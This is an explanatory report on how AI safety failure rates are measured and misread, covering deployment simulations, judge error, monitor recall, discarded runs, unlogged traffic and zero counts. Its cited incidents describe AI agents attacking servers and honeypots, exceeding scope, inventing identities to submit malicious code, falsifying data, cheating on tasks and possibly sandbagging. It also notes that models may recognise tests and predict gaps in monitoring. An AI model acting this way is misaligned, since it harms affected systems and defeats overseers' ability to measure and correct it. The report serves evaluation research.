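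When a rate changes little, the previous rate is a hard prediction to beat. Simulation came closer than the previous rate in only three of the nine categories that moved by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 that moved further. Developers most need to know about these larger changes before a release, so the method may be more useful than it looks on average.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, down from 11.0 for the previous model. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method at present.

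To find the cause of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 respond again to its own users' conversations, so that any difference from its production rate would come from the simulated environment rather than from changes in what users asked. The environment caused most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that it generated the responses with different software from that used in production, and has since corrected the problem.

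Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that simulation can find new problems. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 responses would have revealed it before release. But this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

The evidence that simulation estimates rates better than challenging prompts do is promising but not strong. Simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation of their second hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the results. The correction made their own method look worse, which counts in their favour. But the forecasts they registered before GPT-5.4's release gave p = 0.13, and only an improved version, completed after the release but before they saw the outcomes, showed a clear advantage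 (p = 0.006).

The search found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the third hypothesis held. This assumes the search would detect any that occurred at least ten times.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 forecasts. But the rates ranged from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000, so anyone who knew which misbehaviours were common and which were rare would also achieve a high correlation.

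Representative traffic also changes over time. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' hidden instructions may explain some of this variation, which can make a forecast wrong even if the simulated environment is perfect. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

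Outside testers have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the team repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the grader could not read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders usually cannot see, the average error on misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though the difference could be due to chance. An outsider could use such forecasts to spot a large problem, but not to rank two similar models with much confidence.

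### Weighting by prevalence

An easier way to estimate the rate in real use is to adjust the results of an existing test. Yu and colleagues do this by weighting each category's failure rate by its prevalence, or share of real queries. However, two rows in their table for Claude 3 Haiku are miscalculated. The published table lists violence as nearly ten times as frequent as sexual content, but the correct calculation makes sexual content about six times as frequent as violence.

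The method relies on the fact that the overall rate of harmful output is the sum, over all categories, of each category's share of traffic multiplied by the failure rate on that traffic. A test, however, measures only the failure rate on its own prompts.

The figures for GPT-5.4 show how large the error can be. This table compares the production rates from Williams and colleagues with estimates calculated by multiplying the model's failure rates on challenging prompts by the WildChat shares that Yu and colleagues used.

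| Category | Share of WildChat queries | Failures on challenging prompts | Weighted estimate per 100,000 | Production rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 6.7% | 397 | 110.2 |
| Violence | 0.79% | 16.9% | 134 | 13.7 |
| Hate | 0.14% | 5.7% | 8 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 1.3% | 0.7 | 3.7 |

The weighted estimates are wrong by factors of about 4 to 10, but they are far closer than the unweighted rates and correctly rank sexual content first. The estimates for sexual content and violence are too high, as expected from deliberately difficult prompts. Those for hate and self-harm are too low, perhaps because people use ChatGPT differently now, or because some failures occur in conversations that nobody would have classified as hate or self-harm. The categories do not match exactly, since the WildChat figure for violence includes extremism.

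### Prompts that break no policy

Weighting also works only if the prompts are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for their comparison of jailbreaks. The set has ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of content that AI companies' policies restrict, but many of them are innocuous. The prompts on adult content include a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how adult websites' paid subscriptions work.

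Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks using the set's political prompts succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts with OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break it for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence of whether the models would break the rules.

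Harmless prompts in a test set raise failure rates and can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose 20 of 100 supposedly harmful prompts are harmless. A model that refuses the 80 harmful ones and answers the other 20 gets a failure rate of 20%. A model that refuses all 100 gets 0% and looks safer, but it is only less useful.

Developers' own tests have the same weakness. GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the challenging prompts on hate, more than twice GPT-5.4's rate of 5.7%. OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. Developers have much more reason to investigate a score that suddenly gets worse than one that improves, so mistakes that make a model look safe are more likely to go uncorrected.

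### Tests that a model can recognise

Difficult and mislabelled prompts tend to make a model look worse than it is, but a model can also look better than it is if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of production conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

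Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as tests and in 10% of the rest. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests, its measured rate will be about 1.1%. If it misclassifies 5.4% of real conversations as tests, its rate in real use will be about 9.5%, almost nine times the measured rate.

However, a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task, or change its behaviour because of it. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that its alignment was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests, depending on the group, and in 0.018% of production conversations. It reasoned about how its work would be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming, in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests and 0.12% of production conversations. These rates could also miss awareness that a model does not put into words.

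Starting from real conversations brought simulated deployments much closer to real use, with all three rates within a factor of 2.6 of their production values. The experiment did not include OpenAI's challenging prompts, which also come from real conversations and may be harder to recognise as tests than the traditional ones.

Simulations of coding agents are harder to make convincing, because the agents use tools that read and change files, websites and other external systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing simulated work with real work mistook the simulation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

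### GPT-6 Astra and the fall from 48% to 0%

A low rate is also hard to interpret when the test resembles situations the developer trained the model to handle. This problem is central to a dispute over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Over the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on difficult hacking problems from the ExploitGym benchmark. In each problem, the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag.

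OpenAI then built a new test from some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. It placed a second flag in the surrounding test system as a honeypot (a deliberate temptation) and counted how often a model attacked it instead of the assigned target. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exceeded its authorised scope in this way 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that Astra did so 0% of the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Sol's rate at 55.4% with maximum reasoning effort, and Astra's again at zero.

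On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI clarified that it had not built honeypot training environments to target this test or to reproduce the Hugging Face incident, but that its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. On this account, the test measured whether the effects of that training carried over to an unfamiliar situation. The company also cautioned that a rate of zero did not prove that Astra would respect every limit in real use, since the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult problems.

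Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, interpreted the falls to near zero differently. The AI publication Transformer quoted him as calling them "indicative of whack-a-mole", meaning that OpenAI had suppressed particular misbehaviours without fixing the drives behind them. If he is right, Astra should have improved more on tests that resemble the incident than on others. The system card has enough other results to check this roughly.

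| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Trying to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Causing harmful outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

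The first two tests draw on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents communicated through a message board, and the rates on both fell from more than half to zero. The rates on the last three fell by factors of two to six. This pattern fits Greenblatt's explanation. But OpenAI built two of the tests, the one with the automated reviewer and the one with the warnings, after it had finished training Astra, so it cannot have trained the model on them. Astra improved on both, so some of the improvement seems to be general.

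For ordinary work, the last row is probably the best guide. OpenAI gave both models the same 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's. That 53% fall is substantial, but much smaller than a fall from 48% to 0%. It applies only to OpenAI's employees, whose work differs from the public's.

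A small change in a test's instructions can greatly change the rate. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%), for example by submitting malicious code to a software project under a false identity. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 (0.4%). A developer could truthfully report that Astra exceeded its scope in 0%, 0.4% or 12% of runs on hacking tasks, depending on which test the developer chose.

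Evaluation awareness makes all of these figures less certain. In AISI's test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

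OpenAI's coding simulation had less of this problem, though Astra still expressed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its responses, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that awareness does not explain the improvement, but the check only catches awareness that appears in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. Transformer reported public concerns from two OpenAI researchers, both of whom co-wrote the deployment-simulation study. Tomek Korbak was worried about the decline in monitoring, and Marcus Williams feared that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it disliked.

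Outsiders can make these comparisons only when a developer describes its test prompts. On an internal test of hallucination, meaning false statements by a model, OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gave almost no details of the test, not even the number of items. Without such details, readers cannot tell whether the rates describe ordinary questions or difficult ones.

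### Why testers still need hard cases

Representative samples often miss rare catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it, yet a service with hundreds of millions of users could produce it many times. Old conversations may also lack anything that would trigger a failure involving a tool only the new model has. Testers have to construct such situations themselves.

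A single confirmed failure can be valuable even if nobody knows how often it would happen. Chouldechova and colleagues accept adversarial testing as a kind of "existence proof" but criticise the rates that people calculate from it. AISI's finding that Astra would invent identities to get malicious code accepted is useful to someone designing safeguards, whether the true rate is 12% or far lower.

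Hard prompts are also an efficient way to compare models. If two models produce harassment in 0.05% and 0.06% of turns, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations to tell them apart reliably. A few thousand hard prompts might be enough, provided that the model that does better on them also does better in general.

That condition can fail if the prompts come from one model's mistakes. Suppose an older and a newer model each fail on 1% of prompts, but mostly on different ones. On a set made from the older model's failures, the older model would have a failure rate near 100% and the newer model a rate near 1%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its test of known jailbreaks, where it expected older models to do worse because the prompts were designed to break them. Drawing equal numbers of prompts from each model's failures would make the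 comparison fairer.

Challenging sets are also limited to failures that someone has already seen or imagined. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed (81%) covered only known risks with prompts fixed in advance, and just two looked for entirely unforeseen failures. Few people would think to write a test for something as odd as calculator hacking, but it turns up in a large sample of ordinary conversations.

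Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches through stratified sampling, in which testers sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the imbalance. Suppose a filter marks 1% of all conversations as risky, and a new model fails in 2% of them. A tester who samples 10,000 marked conversations will find about 200 failures, and multiplying the 2% by the 1% gives an overall rate of 0.02%. A uniform sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about two failures. The tester still needs to sample some unmarked conversations, because there are 99 times as many of them. If the model fails in just 0.01% of unmarked conversations, they account for a third of all its failures.

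## Which outputs are judged, discarded or never seen

An output counts correctly towards a safety rate only if the developer logs it, samples it, judges it correctly and keeps the result. Harmful and harmless outputs can drop out at different rates at any of these steps, which makes the published rate differ from the true one even when the prompts are a fair sample of real use.

### Judge error

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If p is the true rate of harmful outputs, the judge flags TPR × p of all outputs correctly and FPR × (1 − p) wrongly, so:

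measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose 0.05% of a chatbot's responses are harmful, and the judge flags 95% of harmful responses (its TPR) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its FPR). In a million responses, the judge flags 475 of the 500 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,500 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 0.15%, three times the true rate, and two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

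False alarms can also make progress look smaller than it is. If the next model halves the true rate to 0.025%, the measured rate falls by only about 16%, from 0.147% to 0.124%.

The same judge slightly underestimates high rates. If a model fails on 17.8% of a challenging set, this judge gives a rate of 17.0%, because there are more harmful responses to miss and fewer harmless ones to wrongly flag. The two errors cancel out at a true rate of about 2%. A developer who uses the same judge for challenging prompts and ordinary traffic will therefore understate the gap between their failure rates.

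Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it turns 0.147% back into 0.05%.

For rare harms, the correction works only if the tester knows the FPR very precisely. If the tester thought the FPR was 0.12% when it was really 0.10%, the corrected rate would be 0.029%. At 0.15%, it would be slightly below zero. A tester who tries the judge on 1,000 harmless responses should expect one false alarm, but that result is compatible with an FPR anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%. Estimating the FPR to within a tenth of its true value would take nearly 400,000 labelled responses. If those came from ordinary traffic, about 200 of them would be harmful, and the tester could estimate the rate of harmful responses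 from the labels without using the judge.

Testers can also correct the rate directly, without estimating the TPR and FPR separately. The judge scores every response, people label a small random sample, and the tester adjusts the overall rate by the average difference between the judge's and people's labels in that sample. If the judge flags 6.0% of 100,000 responses, and in a random 1,000 it flags 62 where people find 46 harmful, the corrected rate is 6.0% − 1.6%, or 4.4%. Statisticians have recently developed this idea as prediction-powered inference, which also gives confidence intervals. A random sample of 1,000 is still too small for a harm that occurs once in 2,000 responses.

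### Judges that disagree about harm

Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same outputs. They used the GCG jailbreak to put 520 harmful requests to each of two older models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The first author labelled the 1,040 responses and counted 48 successful attacks, a rate of 4.6%. This table covers four of the judges, with rates calculated from the study's counts.

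| Judge | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate was the closest of the four to the human rate, although 45 of its 58 flags were wrong. Its misses and false alarms happened to nearly cancel out. A plausible measured rate is therefore poor evidence that the judge is accurate.

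The judges' errors also differed between the two models. Human labels gave similar rates for Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%). OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% for Llama-2 and 7.7% for Llama-3, while the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, though the HarmBench difference could be due to chance. A researcher could therefore conclude that either model was the more vulnerable, depending on which judge they used.

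If a tester used the same true and false positive rates for both models, the Rogan-Gladen correction would make OpenAI Moderation's comparison worse, giving rates of −4.8% for Llama-2 and 14.0% for Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation had 11 false alarms on Llama-2 and 34 on Llama-3, mostly because it was given each response without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A tester therefore needs separate error rates for each model, and probably for each kind of prompt.

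Some disagreements were about what counts as harm. Llama-3 answered one request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues themselves counted instructions for weapons or hacking as a success even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm.

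The human labels here came from a single person. Another person could reasonably label some outputs differently, which would change the TPRs and FPRs in the table. Chouldechova and colleagues call the ideal criterion an "oracle" and note that testers usually have no direct access to it. The human labels are a substitute for it. Correcting a judge's rate makes it agree with the labels, which is an improvement only if the labels match the harm of interest.

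Many researchers don't state their criterion for harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only five developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and 18 left the decision to the judge model. The cutoff on a judge's scale can also change the success rate substantially. When a model judge rated the responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

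### When people check only flagged cases

Developers often have people check the responses that an automated judge has flagged. This removes false alarms but not misses. In the example of a million responses, reviewers who checked every flag would confirm 475 harmful responses, so the published rate would be 0.0475%, close to the true 0.05%. But they would never see the 25 that the judge missed, so if they estimated the judge's recall from the cases they had checked, they would get 100%.

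This is verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983 for medical tests. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive scan than after a negative one, so a study that includes only patients who had a biopsy will make the scan seem to miss fewer cases than it does.

The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases too, and weight each one by the number of cases it represents. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and reviewers confirm that 60 of those are harmful. They also read a random tenth of the 9,900 unflagged transcripts and find four harmful ones, which represent about 40 in total. The monitor's recall is therefore about 60 out of 100, rather than the 60 out of 64 that a simple count would give, and about 1.0% of all transcripts are harmful. Because the correction relies on only four cases, the recall could plausibly be anywhere from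 37% to 85%.

A monitor can have high recall on known cases and still miss many borderline ones. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a monitor that rated misbehaviour in internal coding work from 0 to 4. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of at least 3 in 97.6% of its attempts. On another 63 that OpenAI considered borderline, the figure was 69%. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably not see most of the other 31%. If all 84 transcripts should have been rated 3, the monitor's overall recall would be about 76%.

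The 97.6% recall is also less precise than it looks. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, so the 210 ratings cover only 21 cases. If an earlier version of the monitor had helped to find those cases, verification bias would make the recall too high.

New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to catch. OpenAI tested this by removing or stripping down the description of one category at a time in the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3 or above. OpenAI was therefore developing extra stages to pass unusual cases with lower ratings to reviewers.

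These figures affect how to read OpenAI's estimate that GPT-5.5 reached severity 3 in 0.01% of the simulated coding work OpenAI tested. If the monitor catches only half of some unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour, the true rate for that kind is twice the measured one. But a monitor that wrongly gave a 3 to one harmless transcript in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% by itself. Recall alone cannot show which error is larger, because it measures only how much misbehaviour the monitor catches, not how often it flags harmless transcripts.

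Losses compound when a monitoring system has several stages. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 account of how it monitors its staff's use of Claude. One monitor reads a 25% sample of potentially consequential actions by common coding agents. A second stage filters that monitor's flags. It reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the cases Anthropic tested it also discarded most of the true positives. People read about 50 of the remaining transcripts a week.

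Suppose such a system samples 25% of transcripts, the first stage catches 90% of the harmful ones in the sample, and the second keeps 40% of those. Then only 9% of harmful transcripts reach a person. The developer can correct for the sampling by dividing by 0.25, but correcting for the harmful transcripts lost at the two stages requires good estimates of each stage's recall. The sampling correction also assumes that the model behaves the same in sampled and unsampled work. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough situational awareness could, in principle, predict some of the gaps in its monitoring.

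A count from a retrospective search has a similar weakness, because it includes only the incidents the search found. Anthropic's review found three in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. If it missed any, the true rate is higher. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, dates and types of evaluation the runs covered, or whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones.

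### Discarded runs

Testers also have to decide what to do with runs that don't go as planned. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the task length (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

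METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The time horizon measures capability rather than safety. METR published all three results, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on how cheating runs are counted.

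A simpler example shows why the results differ. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester discards the five cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding assumes that the model would have done as well on the discarded tasks as on the rest, so it is not a neutral compromise, even though its result always falls between the other two. If the model cheats mostly when it cannot find an honest solution, discarding those runs makes it look more capable than it is.

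In METR's data, discarding runs also left several informative long tasks with no results. The 71-hour estimate therefore depends heavily on the remaining tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve, which helps explain its wide confidence interval.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. The second measure might interest someone worried about what the model could do to a poorly secured system. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates depend on detecting the cheating, because both count an undetected cheat as an honest success.

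The same choice arises in safety tests when runs crash or time out. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, an agent takes a harmful action in 10, and another 200 crash before anyone can judge them. The harmful share is 1.0% if the crashed runs count as safe and 1.25% if the tester drops them. It could be as high as 21% if every crashed run included a harmful action. That extreme is unlikely, but harmful actions such as deleting files or disabling a monitor could cause crashes. Testers should at least report how many runs they excluded and why, and read a sample of any records those runs left.

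### Abstention

A model can also remove outputs from the denominator by declining to answer. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, which a model answers correctly 95% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it answers correctly 30% of the time. If it answers everything, it gets 69 right and 31 wrong. If it instead says "I don't know" to 30 of the hard questions, it gets about 60 right and 10 wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts rises from 69% to 86%, although it is no better at answering them.

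This improvement may be real. The user gets 21 fewer wrong answers and nine fewer correct ones. The user is better off if a wrong answer does more than about 0.43 (9/21) times as much harm as a correct answer does good. That is probably true for medical advice, but it may not be for identifying a half-remembered film.

Accuracy on attempted questions is misleading when it is used to measure knowledge or to compare models that abstain at different rates. A model could reach 100% by answering one very easy question and declining the rest. Comparing two models only on the questions that both attempted does not fully solve the problem, because it leaves out hard questions that one model declined and the other got wrong. Publishing the shares of all questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined avoids this, because users can then decide how heavily to count wrong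 answers.

Leaving refusals out of a harm rate can make a safer model look worse. Suppose one model answers 500 of 1,000 requests and 50 of the answers are harmful, while a more cautious model answers 200 of the same requests and 40 of the answers are harmful. The cautious model has a higher harm rate per answer (20% compared with 10%) but a lower harm rate per request (4% compared with 5%). A user who sent all 1,000 requests to the cautious model would receive 10 fewer harmful answers and 300 more refusals.

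### Unlogged traffic

Judging and sampling errors are easier to correct if the developer still has the outputs. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a large gap in its safeguards that also seems to have affected its records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's Risk Report covers about 133 million exchanges on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, these exchanges ran without the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had access.

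thezvi gives the same numbers of people and exchanges, and likewise attributes the gap to a flag that marked the traffic as internal. The Next Web adds that the flag switched off logging as well, and quotes Anthropic as writing that the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Raw transcripts did survive, so Anthropic could search them later, but its normal review process would not have seen them.

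A rate calculated from the ordinary logs could not have reflected harm in these exchanges, because none of it would have been recorded. Adding the exchanges to the denominator would have made the rate misleadingly low. If a developer had a billion logged exchanges with 1,000 confirmed harmful answers, the rate would be 1 per million. Including another 133 million unlogged exchanges would lower it to 0.88 per million, and the service would look 12% safer because of the missing records.

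If a share u of all traffic is unlogged and the rate in the logged part is r, the overall rate must lie between two limits:

(1 − u) × r ≤ overall rate ≤ (1 − u) × r + u

The overall rate is at its lower limit if none of the unlogged outputs were harmful, and at its upper limit if all of them were. With 10% of traffic unlogged and a logged rate of 0.01%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.009% to about 10%. A rate near 10% is implausible, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the logs.

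The usual way to narrow the range is to assume that unlogged traffic resembles logged traffic. That would have been a poor assumption for Anthropic's contractors, because no classifier was blocking their requests and some were red-teamers whose job was to ask for harmful content. The assumption may also fail for the business and API traffic that OpenAI left out of its deployment simulations.

Anthropic later provided some of the missing evidence by having Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for harmful biological content. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the 378, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses.

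This is reassuring about the transcripts that people read, but it doesn't give a rate of harmful answers. Staff read 92 of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, or about 8%, and confidence in the unflagged ones depends on Sonnet 5's recall. The search also covered people's requests, not the models' answers. Dividing 1,197 transcripts by 133 million exchanges gives about 9 per million, but the units don't match, because one transcript can contain many exchanges.

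A developer that publishes a rate from its logs should therefore limit the claim to logged traffic and state what share of all traffic was logged. That share can be misestimated even in good faith. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and later acknowledged that it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk.

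## Rare events, zero counts and total harm

Some of the most serious failures are so rare that a test may not find any. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks from its employees, the monitor flagged nothing at severity 4, the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that seem to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. A sample of this size would miss an event that happens once in 100,000 tasks about 58% of the time.

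### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials produce no events is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned in 1983 that observing no events does not mean there is no risk.

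For Astra's 54,218 tasks, the 95% upper bound is 3/54,218, or about 55 per million (1 in 18,000). The true rate could be higher, but a higher rate would give a count of zero less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the bound rises to about 85 per million. The result is also compatible with a true rate of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol had no severity-4 flags on the same tasks either, so this result does not show which model is safer.

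The bound applies to flagged cases, but the monitor may miss some real ones. If it catches only half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 111 per million. According to OpenAI, severity 4 has appeared only as a false alarm or in artificial cases made to test the monitor. So nobody knows how well the monitor would detect a real case.

A zero is hard to interpret without the number of trials. OpenAI's table of simulated office work lists destructive actions at 2.9% for Sol and 0.0% for Astra, but not the number of runs. With 100 runs, the upper bound for Astra would be about 3%, no better than Sol's rate. With no failures in 10,000 runs, it would be 0.03%, but a rate rounded to 0.0% could include as many as four failures.

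Kaur calculated how often a model with a given rate of harm would produce no harmful output in a test. The smallest test here is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed.

| True rate of harm | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
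| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a rate of 1 in 100 and almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur also expresses this as a change in belief. Suppose a regulator thinks it equally likely that a model's rate is 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean trials, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 trials reduce the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%.

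Kaur argues from such calculations that critics have been too dismissive of clean results, noting that at a rate of 1% a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. The figure is correct but easy to misread, because both results are evidence of safety. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so seeing only one also suggests that the lower rate is the true one.

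A zero count can be very strong evidence when there is a good comparison. In Apollo Research's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, and Astra falsified nothing. At the rate in the ordinary runs, Astra would have falsified data in about 34 of these, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the zero if the runs were independent. The explanation in the prompt almost certainly changed what Astra did in this test.

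### Related prompts and smaller samples

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test prompts often come in families. A tester might write ten versions of one request for malware, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the other nine. Statisticians estimate the effect of this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family, and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different families) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 526 independent ones.

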